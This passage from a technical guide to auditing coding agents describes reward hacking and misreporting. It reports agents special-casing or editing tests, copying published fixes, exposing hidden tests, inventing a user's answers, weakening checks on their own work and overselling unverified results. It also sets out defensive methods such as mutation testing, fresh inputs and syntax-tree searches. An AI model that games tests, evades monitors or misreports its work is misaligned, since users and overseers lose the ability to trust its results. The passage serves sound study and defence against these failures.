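| Thaman | Six kinds of shortcut in multi-step tasks | No consistent pattern |

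A stronger model is more likely to find an honest solution when one exists, which lowers Δ. Much of the improvement in SpecBench may therefore come from fewer honest failures. ImpossibleBench removes the honest solution, so extra ability can only help a model find a way round the tests.

Thaman's figures suggest that a model's exploit rate depends on its training as well as its ability. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model but had different later training, and their rates were 0.6% and 13.9%. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning from other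 differences in the later training.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available, and the measured rate of shortcut use rose for all 13 models. Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.2%, an increase too small to be reliable on its own, and o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%. A stronger model may therefore show a lower rate on a fixed benchmark because the tasks are easy for it, so an auditor should not assume that the rate will stay low on harder work.

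In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a more recent report by Cursor, which sells a coding tool, Jain compared agents' scores on real, already repaired software bugs with and without access to the internet and the project's later history. On one set of bugs, at the highest effort setting, removing that access lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 0.3 points, Opus 4.7's by 4.3 and Opus 4.8's by 9.1. GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and the newer GPT-5.5 lost 3.4, so the loss did not grow between those versions. The agents had mostly found and copied the published repair, which NIST calls solution contamination. Unlike special-cased code, a copied repair usually works, but the score no longer measures whether the agent can fix the bug.

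METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The larger figure is outside the range in which METR considers the test reliable.

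Rogero also reports that METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode tasks. This rate doesn't show how often the model would do so in ordinary coding. It also counts only detected cases, and reviewers can miss some, as NIST warns about its own reviews of agent logs.

### Instructions and read-only tests

The easiest precaution is to tell the agent not to cheat, but the results vary widely. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and report flawed tests. A similar change on SWE-bench only reduced it from 66% to 54%. In BAITBENCH, a rule against exploiting leaks and duplicates lowered the average rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. The instruction is worth including, but an auditor still has to check whether the agent followed it.

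Making the tests read-only prevents the agent from editing them. The auditor can get much the same protection afterwards by discarding the agent's copy of the tests and running the originals. The agent's code can also pass an equality test by returning an object defined to equal everything. To block this, the auditor can run the code in a separate process and compare its printed output with the expected text.

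An agent can still special-case tests that it can read but not edit. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but agents then did worse on the ordinary tasks, where seeing the tests had helped them. BAITBENCH used a read-only scorer, but the judges still classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, because the shortcuts were in the data.

Thaman combined several safeguards, including stricter output checks, protected files and less access to material the task did not require. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the task completion rate hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%.

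Auditors also have to keep the agent from discovering the hidden tests. In Rogero's account of METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a task's hidden tests by placing exploits in its intermediate submissions. An auditor can avoid this by writing or selecting the hidden tests after the agent has finished.

### Fresh inputs

For many functions, an auditor can generate thousands of such tests. The code below checks `accuracy` on random lists built so that the right result is known in advance.

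```python
for trial in range(1000):
    right, wrong, unreadable = random.choices(range(1, 50), k=3)
    answers = ["yes"] * right + ["no"] * wrong + [None] * unreadable
    truth = ["yes"] * len(answers)
    expected = right / len(answers)
    assert abs(accuracy(answers, truth) - expected) < 1e-9
```

The second line draws three numbers between 1 and 49. The next two lines build a list of answers, using those numbers as the counts of right, wrong and unreadable ones, and a matching list in which the right answer is always "yes". The last line allows for tiny rounding differences. The special-cased function fails in the first round because every list contains an unreadable answer.

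The auditor knows the expected value from how they built the list, not from the agent's code. But random inputs test only what the generator varies. Here the right answer is always "yes", so a function that just counted the word "yes" would pass all 1,000 rounds. The auditor should repeat them with "no" as the right answer.

### Searching the syntax tree

A program can also search code for traces of special-casing. Before Python runs a script, it builds a syntax tree with a separate node for each function, condition and fixed value. The standard `ast` module gives access to this tree. The lines below list every place where a function returns a fixed value. The variable `source` holds the text of the agent's code.

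```python
for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Return) and isinstance(node.value, ast.Constant):
        print(node.lineno, node.value.value)
```

For the `accuracy` function, this prints `3 0.75`, meaning that line 3 returns 0.75. The auditor can then look for 0.75 in the tests. The search would also find an error handler that returns "not a complaint" for every failed prediction.

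Many of the hits will be harmless, since a function can correctly return 0 for an empty list. An agent can also easily evade the search by storing 0.75 in a variable and returning the variable. The search would miss the 2,900-line table too. The auditor should therefore also search the whole project, including data files, for large tables and for the tests' expected outputs.

### Tests with a ceiling

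Test designers can also make a perfect score impossible for honest code, so that a score well above the best honest score is evidence of cheating. *Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?* (2026) introduces CapCode, which builds such coding tasks using randomised tests. The paper also proposes a training reward that discourages models from exceeding the best honest score, and reports that it reduced cheating.

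*CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) changes each question in a question-and-answer benchmark so that several answers are acceptable, then randomly selects one to count as correct. A maths question might ask the model to either add one to the solution or subtract one from it. If each question has L equally likely answers, even a model that solves every question has an expected score of only 1/L, so the ceiling is 50% with two answers.

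An honest model can score slightly above the ceiling by luck, so the auditor needs a threshold. On 100 questions with two acceptable answers each, a model that solves every problem has about a 4% chance of scoring 59 or more, so a score of 59 would be significant at the usual 5% level. A score of 90 would leave almost no doubt that information about the chosen answers had leaked.

A score above a test's ceiling can reveal overfitting even if nobody has seen the answers. Ishida and colleagues took three models that each scored about 40% on a set of maths problems with a 50% ceiling. They then combined the models repeatedly, using only the total score to choose which combinations to keep, and the final combination scored 56.5%. An agent that keeps resubmitting code to a hidden scorer could overfit in the same way.

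A score below the ceiling does not rule out cheating. If a model solves all 100 questions and also has the chosen answers to ten of them, its expected score is 55, which is below the threshold. More cheating can go undetected in a weaker model, because its score without cheating is further below the ceiling. If it solves only 40 of every 100 questions and has the chosen answers to 20, its expected score is about 36.

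## Tests that cannot fail

A held-out test is useful because its expected value does not come from the agent. When an agent writes both a function and its tests, it can build the same mistake into both. In the code below, the user again wants unreadable answers to count as wrong. The agent wrote a helper function, `readable`, and also uses it in the test.

```python
def readable(answers, truth):
    return [(a, t) for a, t in zip(answers, truth) if a is not None]

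def accuracy(answers, truth):
    pairs = readable(answers, truth)
    return sum(a == t for a, t in pairs) / len(pairs)

def test_accuracy():
    answers = ["yes", "no", None, "yes", "no"]
    truth = ["yes", "no", "no", "no", "no"]
    pairs = readable(answers, truth)
    expected = sum(a == t for a, t in pairs) / len(pairs)
    assert accuracy(answers, truth) == expected
```

Suppose an accuracy function is tested on five answers, of which three are right, one is wrong and one is unreadable. The accuracy should be 0.6, but the function uses `readable` to drop the unreadable answer and returns 0.75. The test also uses `readable` to compute its expected value, so it gets 0.75 too and passes. This test is self-referential because its expected value comes from the code it is testing. Longer or more varied lists of answers would not help, since `readable` would drop the same answers from both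 calculations.

The repair is to replace the last three lines with a value worked out by hand:

```python
    assert accuracy(answers, truth) == 0.6  # 3 right out of 5 questions
```

The test now fails until the agent corrects the function.

A typed-in value is not always independent of the code being tested, though. The agent might run the faulty function, see 0.75 and paste that number into the assertion. Mughal and Bilal point out that two assertions can look identical even when one encodes a written specification and the other only a guess. The auditor therefore has to recalculate the value, which is easy for five questions but impractical for a thousand.

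### What the code does and what it should do

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) examines whether language models write tests for the intended behaviour of code or for its actual behaviour. Four models wrote assertions and judged existing ones for correct and deliberately broken versions of code from 24 Java projects. The models mostly followed what the code did, and in some conditions they judged fewer than half of the assertions correctly. They did up to 15% better when the tests had meaningful names, which hinted at the programmer's intention. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, are now old.

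Newer work shows the same problem. For *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis examined 145 past changes to SciPy, pandas and Qiskit, three Python projects that scientists use. They planted small faults that each project's own tests missed, then had a language model write tests for the faulty code without showing it the correct version. They then ran each test on both versions.

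| On the faulty code | On the correct code | Effect of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault |
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault |
| Passes | Passes | Does not distinguish them |
| Fails | Fails | Invalid |

Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. A test that enforces a fault fails when somebody later corrects the code, which makes the correction look like a new bug. Between 83% and 91% of these tests still enforced their fault after several further changes to the project.

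The low share of revealing tests is partly due to the procedure. The model revised each test up to six times until it passed on the faulty code, so it often had to remove the assertion that would have exposed the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues copied this rule from existing test-writing tools. A coding agent that keeps editing until everything passes works in much the same way.

One precaution is to have the agent write the tests before it sees the code. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gives agents only a program's specification, then counts how many faulty versions of the program their tests detect. It discards any test that rejects the correct program. According to the benchmark's subtitle, agents "struggle to generate strong test suites from specifications". Writing tests without seeing the code removes one source of error, but the agent still has to work out the right expected values.

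A second program can supply a test's expected values if the inputs are valid. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, tested this on programming-competition problems. When they treated one accepted solution's output as correct, altering test inputs seemed to improve the detection of faulty programs by 11 to 13 percentage points. After they removed every test on which the other accepted solutions disagreed or failed, the change was only between −1.5 and 2.2 points. Two reviewers examined a sample of the disputed inputs and agreed that about 94% broke the rules of the problem, which means they had no correct output for a test to expect.

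### Mocks

Tests often cannot use the real components of an experiment. For example, a language model may cost money to call, and its answers may vary. Programmers therefore replace such a component with a mock, which returns a fixed response. This becomes a problem when the mock replaces the part that needs testing.

```python
def test_run(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(evaluation, "accuracy", lambda answers, truth: 0.87)
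    assert evaluation.run("messages.csv") == 0.87
```

The second line replaces `accuracy` with a function that always returns 0.87. The test checks that `run` passes this number on, but it would pass even if the real `accuracy` counted incorrectly. A better test would replace only the language model, have the mock return the five answers from the earlier example, and check that the real `accuracy` computes 0.6 from them.

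Agents add mocks more often than other contributors. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, analysed more than 1.2 million commits made in 2025 to 2,168 software projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. They identified mocks by names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and 94 of the 100 cases they checked by hand were correct. These figures don't measure how many of the mocks were excessive, because a commit that mocks a paid service counts the same as one that mocks the scoring function.

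Mocks can also make a test stricter by recording how the code used them. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment function that may contact the bank up to three times if a request times out. In the test, a mock bank times out once and then approves the payment. Correct code stops after the second call. A faulty version makes a third call but still reports success, so checking only the final result misses the extra call. The test needs a mock assertion, which here checks that the code called the bank exactly twice.

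Ning and colleagues removed the mocks and mock assertions from 165 sets of tests and asked models to restore them. On the Java tasks, DeepSeek-v4-pro produced passing tests 44% of the time on its own and 71% to 89% of the time inside three coding agents. The agents could run the tests and fix errors, but their mock assertions matched the originals less closely. The model scored 70 on its own and 57 to 67 inside the agents on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises missing and surplus assertions. An assertion can differ from the original and still be sound, but the agents' higher pass rate did not come from more faithful checks. The researchers also sorted 660 failures into ten types of error, many of which a passing test can hide.

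### Assertions that never take effect

A test can contain a correct assertion and still check nothing.

```python
def test_results():
    for row in load_results("results/"):
        assert 0 <= row["accuracy"] <= 1

def test_accuracy_value():
    try:
        assert accuracy(answers, truth) == 0.6
    except Exception:
        print("could not check accuracy")
```

If the results folder is empty, the loop in the first test has nothing to go through, so Python never reaches the assertion and the test passes. In the second test, the assertion may fail, but this raises an exception that the `except` block catches. The block only prints a message, so the test still passes. The agent can fix the first test by asserting before the loop that the number of rows is correct, and the second by removing the `try` and `except` lines.

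Some generated tests have no real assertion. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected 14,320 tests that four language models had written for complex Java functions, using four prompting methods. One method was a test-writing tool called Panta, which returned a placeholder in 1,073 of its 3,580 attempts. The placeholder's only assertion was that true is true. The researchers also found tests that caught their own failures, like the second one above.

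An auditor can change a test's expected value to something absurd to expose an assertion that never runs or whose failure the test suppresses. If `test_accuracy_value` still passes with 99 in place of 0.6, its assertion has no effect. This does not work on Panta's placeholder, which fails if "true" is changed to "false", or on a self-referential test, which has no fixed value to change. For those, the auditor has to alter the code being tested and see whether the test still passes.

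### Mutation testing

Programmers often judge tests by line coverage, the share of lines that run during the tests. The self-referential test at the start of this section runs every line of `readable` and `accuracy`, so its coverage is 100%. Coverage shows whether a line ran, not whether an assertion would have failed if the line had been wrong. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the tests generated for one function reached 100% line and branch coverage but detected only 4% of the faults the researchers introduced.

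Wang and colleagues measured this with mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to the code and counts how many the tests detect. Each changed copy is a mutant. The procedure is short:

```python
assert tests_pass(code)
detected, survivors = 0, []
for mutant in make_mutants(code):
    if tests_pass(mutant):
        survivors.append(mutant)
    else:
        detected += 1
```

The first line confirms that the tests pass on the unchanged code, since otherwise a later failure would mean nothing. The loop then runs the tests on one mutant at a time. If any test fails, the tests have detected the mutant, and if they all pass, it has survived. Some survivors are equivalent mutants, whose behaviour is the same as that of the original code, so no test could detect them. A person has to find these among the survivors and leave them out:

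mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

The function below is a corrected version of `accuracy`.

```python
def accuracy(answers, truth):
    correct = 0
    for a, t in zip(answers, truth):
        if a is not None and a == t:
            correct += 1
    return correct / len(truth)
```

The table compares two tests on the same five questions. One asserts only that the result lies between 0 and 1, and the other asserts that it is 0.6.

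| Change to the code | Result | Test for 0 to 1 | Test for 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `correct = 0` becomes `correct = 1` | 0.8 | Passes | **Fails** |
| `a == t` becomes `a != t` | 0.2 | Passes | **Fails** |
| `and` becomes `or` | 0.8 | Passes | **Fails** |
| `+= 1` becomes `-= 1` | −0.6 | **Fails** | **Fails** |
| `/` becomes `*` | 15 | **Fails** | **Fails** |
| `a is not None` becomes `True` | 0.6 | Passes | Passes |

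The last mutant is equivalent to the original code, because an unreadable answer never equals "yes" or "no" and the comparison `a == t` already rejects it. Of the other five mutants, the range test detects two and scores 40%, while the test for 0.6 detects all five and scores 100%. A test that got its expected value from a second call to `accuracy` would score zero. All three tests have 100% line coverage.

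Even this equivalence assumes that no label is missing. If the answer and the label were both `None`, the original would count the question as wrong and the mutant would count it as right. An auditor who knows that labels can be missing should treat the mutant as a real gap in the tests and add a test for this case.

Mutants that survive the tests show where the tests need work. Wang and colleagues describe a date-checking function and a mutant in which "less than 1" has become "less than or equal to 1", so it rejects the first of April. A test with day 0 cannot detect the change because both versions reject day 0, so the tests need a case with day 1. In *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large software changes, the original tests detected 61% of 1,688 mutants. Coding agents then wrote tests aimed at the survivors, and each new test had to assert an outcome stated in the written proposal for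 the change. The original and new tests together detected 96%.

Barnes names two Python packages, mutmut and cosmic-ray, that create and test the mutants automatically. Barnes considers the method especially important when a single agent writes the code, writes the tests, and judges the tests.

### An expected value that moves with the fault

Self-reference can be much harder to see than in `test_accuracy`. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes a case in a working air traffic control simulator whose property tests had passed on every change for a month. Property tests generate many random situations and check a general rule in each.

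One rule concerned the holding pattern, an oval that an aircraft flies repeatedly while waiting to land. The oval should be twice as wide as the aircraft's turn radius, and the test allowed a deviation of 6%. One mutant lowered the holding speed from 230 to 200 knots. Turn radius is proportional to the square of the speed, so the oval shrank to (200/230)² ≈ 0.76 of its proper width. The test still passed, although the 24% error was four times the tolerance.

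It passed because it calculated the expected width from the speed at which the simulated aircraft was flying. Suppose the correct width is 3 nautical miles. The mutant produces an oval 2.27 miles wide, and the test, using the same wrong speed, expects 2.27 miles. In general, if a fault multiplies both the measured width m and the expected width e by a factor k, then

km / ke = m / e,

and the test compares the same ratio as before. More random situations would not have helped.

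Canedo distinguishes four ways the code being tested can influence the verdict. The right-hand column of the table adds a possible counterpart in evaluation code.

| Route | Holding-pattern test | Counterpart in evaluation code |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Calls the simulator's own turn-radius function | Calls `accuracy` to get the expected accuracy |
| Tolerance | Not affected, as the 6% is fixed | Allows a margin of error that the scoring code calculated |
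| Conditions of the comparison | Uses the aircraft's actual speed | Divides by the number of questions that the scoring code kept |
| Test scenario | Sets up the flight with the turn-radius function | Selects test messages with the filter being tested |

Earlier literature had named only the first route. Canedo closed the routes one at a time and reran the tests on the same 46 mutants, of which the tests had originally detected 12. Calculating the turn radius independently of the simulator's function added one, and doing the same for the test scenario added none. Replacing the aircraft's actual speed with the published speed for its altitude added the most, 8 mutants, without adding assertions or changing the simulator.

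The reverse experiment started with a sound test. The simulator ignores signal interruptions of up to four seconds, and the test timed the interruptions itself. Canedo changed the test to read the simulator's timer instead, which a reviewer might well have welcomed as a simplification. The tests then detected 14 of 19 mutants, down from 18. One of the four they no longer detected had altered the line that adds up the elapsed time. In predictions recorded beforehand, Canedo got the direction and size of the effect right but named only two of the four mutants.

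Some cases of self-reference are harmless. Canedo found six cases in 3 of the 12 sets of property tests, and repairing them recovered 12 mutants, 11 of them from just two cases. In those two, the borrowed value determined what the test compared the result with. Repairing a third case recovered the remaining mutant, and repairing the other three recovered none. In one of those three, the borrowed value only set up the scenario. In another, it fed a limit too loose for the error to matter, and in the last, it concerned a measurement that other tests already covered. An auditor should start with the values that a test compares directly with the result.

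The mutants also led Canedo to bugs in the simulator. Many mutants had survived in the code that tells two aircraft on a collision course which should climb and which should descend. Canedo wrote the missing test, and it failed because the simulator sometimes told both aircraft to climb. The log had shown opposite instructions in all 147 recorded cases, but it could not have shown the fault because it recorded the instructions before a later step changed them.

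These measurements can't show how common the problem is elsewhere, because they all come from one simulator and one author, who wrote the code, tests and study with the help of AI models. The same three tests detected all eight recovered mutants, and Canedo describes them as one symptom counted eight ways, so the number overstates the result. The cancellation, however, follows from the algebra and would occur in any system with such a test.

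Canedo had previously tried each test against one hand-picked fault, which did not reveal the problem. The person who chose the faults had also written the tests and had the same blind spots. An agent that breaks its own code to prove its tests work could fail in the same way, so the auditor should choose the mutants or have a tool generate them.

### How strong AI-written tests are

Shi and colleagues measured how strictly AI-written tests check results. They altered the value a function returns and credited a test only if one of its assertions failed. Among the tests that ran and reached the altered code, the models' assertions detected 84% of the changes to returned values. The share was 90% for true-or-false values and 71% for collections such as lists. For exceptions, the errors a function is supposed to raise, it was 63%. When only the contents of a returned object changed, the tests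 detected 53 of 163 changes (33%), and many checked only that the object existed.

The tests did worst on error-handling code. When Shi and colleagues emptied the `catch` blocks, Java's equivalent of `except` blocks in Python, the tests detected the change in only 10% of cases, though this figure includes blocks that the tests never reached. Silent fallbacks are usually in `catch` or `except` blocks, so passing tests are poor evidence that a script has none.

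Agents' tests for real bug fixes do better. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) used 1,962 mutants of code that agents had changed in SWE-bench tasks. The tests that the agents added or edited detected 68% of the mutants, and the benchmark's held-out tests detected 77%. The agents' tests also detected some mutants that both the held-out tests and the project's original tests missed, and these made up 5% of the total. An auditor should therefore keep an agent's tests and add to them. But these figures only measure how well the tests detect changes to the agent's code, and a test that enforces a bug can also detect many such changes.

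Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of AI-written test oracles and found that only 13 used mutation analysis to see whether the oracle caught planted faults, while 52 compared the oracle with a known correct one. Weak or missing assertions were a problem in 38 of the studies.

### Limits of mutation testing

Equivalent mutants take time and judgement to identify, because no program can recognise them all. Canedo examined a random sample of 30 of the 165 mutants that survived every test of the collision code. On the first pass, six of the 30 were dismissed as impossible to detect. Canedo then wrote tests for four of those six, and the tests detected all four. Dismissing surviving mutants too readily raises the mutation score without improving the tests.

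Studies also calculate the score differently. Konstantinou and colleagues divide by all mutants, including equivalent ones. Canedo's first score for the holding-pattern code was 26%, but excluding the mutants in code the tests never ran would have raised it to 41%. Scores are comparable only if they use the same mutants and are calculated the same way.

The running time grows with the number of mutants: if the tests take 20 seconds, 300 mutants take 100 minutes. Barnes warns that running mutants in parallel is awkward because one change can interfere with another unless each has its own copy of the files. An auditor can save time by mutating only the scoring function and the code that selects the data, and by replacing any paid model with a mock.

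Standard mutation tools make only the changes on a fixed list. None of the six mutants of `accuracy` left unreadable answers out of the total, although that was the agent's original mistake. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) proposes showing a language model the tests and asking it to design mutants that those tests would miss. An auditor can also write a few mutants by hand, based on common mistakes in evaluation code.

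Crashes can inflate a test's score. If a mutant starts the count with `correct = None`, Python raises an error when it tries to add 1. Every test then fails, including the one that compares `accuracy` with itself. That test's score would rise from zero to one in six, though it still could not detect a wrong result. Shi and colleagues therefore give no credit for unexpected crashes, and an auditor should count them separately.

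Mutation testing also treats the original code as correct, so it can't detect a wrong specification. Suppose the agent misunderstood the user and thought unreadable answers should be left out. It could write a function that returns 0.75 for the five questions, work out 0.75 by hand for the test, and get a mutation score of 100%. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the expected value with what the user asked for.

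## Docstrings, comments and final messages that claim a check was made

Comments, which follow a `#` sign, explain individual lines of code. A coding agent normally ends its work with a message summarising what it did. The computer does not execute comments, docstrings or final messages, so a false statement in any of them never causes an error. The function below prepares the customer messages for method A.

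```python
def load_split(path):
    """Load the messages, remove duplicates and split them.

    Verified: no overlap between training and test data.
    """
    data = pd.read_csv(path)
    # Method A beats the keyword filter on this split
    return data[:4000], data[4000:]
```

The code reads the file, then returns the first 4,000 messages for training and the rest for testing. No line removes duplicates or compares the two sets.

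The text contains three kinds of unchecked claim. "Remove duplicates" describes behaviour that the code lacks, perhaps because an agent rewrote the function and kept the old docstring. "Verified: no overlap" refers to a check that the agent may have run on this file, run on an earlier version or never run, and the function would look the same in each case. The comment about the keyword filter states a conclusion, which an agent can write before the experiment starts and forget to remove if the keyword filter performs better.

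The auditor can settle the claim about duplicates by reading the function. Checking the claim about overlap requires saved output from the check, and checking the claim about the keyword filter requires the result files. A line such as `print("No overlap found")` needs the same scrutiny unless a condition controls it, even though the computer executes it.

### How a claim spreads

Suppose a second agent writes the project's documentation. It reads the docstring and adds the sentence "We checked the training and test sets for overlap." A third agent, drafting the paper, finds the claim in two places and repeats it with more confidence. The claim now appears in the docstring, the documentation and the paper, but perhaps nobody ever compared the messages.

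*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an August 2026 study by Transluce, describes a real session in which an agent recorded decisions the user had never made. The agent had to ask the user about design choices and save the answers in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen questions came back unanswered. The agent invented the user's choices, saved them as decisions and presented a summary. The user then asked where the answers had come from, but a later agent reading only the file would have had no reason to question them.

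Agents also leave outdated text in place after it has misled them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied the project instruction files that agents read at the start of each session. One file gave the old location of a test folder, and agents tried it in 78 of 80 runs. They generally recovered within a few steps, but no agent in the study's 732 runs corrected an outdated instruction. Agents are supposed to follow instructions, so this is only indirect evidence of how they treat a claim such as "verified".

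### Finding comments that do not match the code

Programmers wrote misleading comments long before they had coding agents. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab et al., 2025) describes early tools that looked for narrow kinds of mismatch between comments and code. iComment searched comments for rules about locks and function calls, then compared the rules with the code, and 61% of its reports were correct. tComment took rules about missing values from Java documentation and compared them with what the code did when it ran. Of its reports, 48% were correct.

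Later tools learned from examples. In 2021, Panthaplackel and colleagues published a dataset that pairs the old version of a comment with the new version of its code. They labeled a pair a mismatch if the programmer had changed both the comment and the code, and a match if the programmer had changed only the code. These labels are easy to produce but unreliable, since programmers often forget to update comments. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 26% to 28% of the mismatch labels were wrong.

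C4RLLaMA, a tool trained on this dataset, had 83% precision on a sample from it. But it flagged all 500 of the real Java functions it was tested on, and only about 8% of the reports that Xu and colleagues sampled were correct.

General language models also flag too much. GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91% of functions, depending on the programming language, often because the documentation left out some detail of the code. DocPrism therefore has a model sort its findings into documented behavior that the code does not implement, contradictions and undocumented details, then discards the undocumented details. It flagged 17% of 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects, with a precision of 63%. About 11% of the functions (0.17 × 0.63) therefore had a real mismatch, and the true share could be higher because nobody examined the functions that DocPrism did not flag.

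In one mismatch, the documentation promised a count equal to the highest index plus one, but the code returned the index without adding one. Xu and colleagues point out that a mismatch does not show whether the documentation or the code is wrong. In evaluation code, an auditor who changed the docstring to match the code might leave a wrong count in the results.

An auditor can search the project's version history for edits that changed a function but not its docstring. Nguyen (2025), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*, built a detector that uses the history of code changes, and it outperformed several larger models by 4% to 11%. Version history will not settle whether a past check was made, because the check may have left no trace in the code.

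### What a wrong comment does to its reader

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how false comments affect a model's reading of code. They asked 17 models to predict the output of short Python programs, first with all comments removed and then with inserted comments that contradicted the code. The false comments lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points, and false print statements lowered it by 13.3. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

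*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports mixed results from research on security reviews. Shahriar and colleagues added notes to functions, such as a claim that an earlier analysis had marked the function safe, and found that all eight models they tested were susceptible to them. Thornton found that adversarial comments had no significant effect on frontier models, but used only 100 samples, which could be too few to detect a modest effect.

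Wrong comments may do less harm when a model is writing code. In *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), correct comments from another model improved the solutions, while wrong ones left the success rate about the same. However, the wrong comments came from problems that the models rarely solved anyway, so the success rate had little room to fall. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that comments generated from buggy code did not help models fix the bugs and sometimes made them slightly worse at it. An agent produces this kind of comment when it documents its own faulty function.

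*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that comments generally did not help programmers judge whether an assertion was correct, and that vague comments made them more confident than they were with no comment.

### Pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a project, with a description for the people who decide whether to accept it. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared 23,247 descriptions by five agents with the changes themselves. They scored each one as

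s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type.

The first part measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change. The second measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, changed. The third measures whether the description's wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch.

Only 1.7% of the pull requests fell below that threshold, and the rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. In a sample of 600 that two of the researchers labelled by hand, 74% of the flagged descriptions were real mismatches, but only 55% of the real mismatches were flagged. If the score were equally accurate on the whole collection, the true rate would be about 1.7% × 0.74 / 0.55 ≈ 2.3%.

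Gong and colleagues also classified 432 partial or serious mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. The researchers advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of these descriptions may be plans that an agent wrote before starting and never carried out.

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the others. Copilot accounts for much of this difference, because it wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched descriptions and reviewers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot's pull requests, the acceptance rates would be about 62% and 82%.

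Other comparisons suggest that agents usually describe their changes well. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions resembled their changes about as closely as people's did. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found agents better than people at describing single commits but worse at summarising whole pull requests. None of these measures would reliably detect a false claim that all tests pass, because running the tests does not change the code.

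### Final messages

Checking such a claim requires comparing the message with the commands the agent ran. Transluce, a research organisation, did this for about 8,600 coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from its own work. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed rubric. The rubric defines overselling as leading a reasonable user to believe that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the evidence in the session supports. A second category, monitor evasion, covers agents that weaken a check on their own work without permission.

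| Sessions | Overselling | Severe overselling | Monitor evasion | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

A case counted as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production. Transluce had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict and concentrated its own checks on those verdicts, so the severe rates are more reliable than the totals.

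The rubric behind the 34.7% counts any unsupported claim at any point in a session, even if it concerns a side issue or the agent later corrected it, so the figure does not mean that a third of final messages were false. In one borderline case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The agent had written the link and put the code online, so the claim may well have been true.

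The users and tasks differed between the two sets of sessions, so the gap between them has no clear explanation. Transluce also warns against using these data to compare models, because people gave different models different work. Claude Opus 4.6 handled about 78% of the SWE-chat sessions, so the figures mostly describe that model.

For the "coding atlas" in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) had 14 combinations of model and agent software each attempt the same six small tasks three times. The projects contained a shortcut that would make the work look finished and a check hidden from the agent. Parikh compared what each agent changed on disk with what it told the user.

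In the 12 runs where an agent could take the shortcut and report the job as done, Codex and Gemini CLI each did so twice, and most combinations never did. Parikh also counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most combinations did none of them.

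Agents differed more when the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex silently went along every time, while Claude Code never did in six replies. All of these results come from small numbers of runs, so a clean record does not rule out occasional misreporting.

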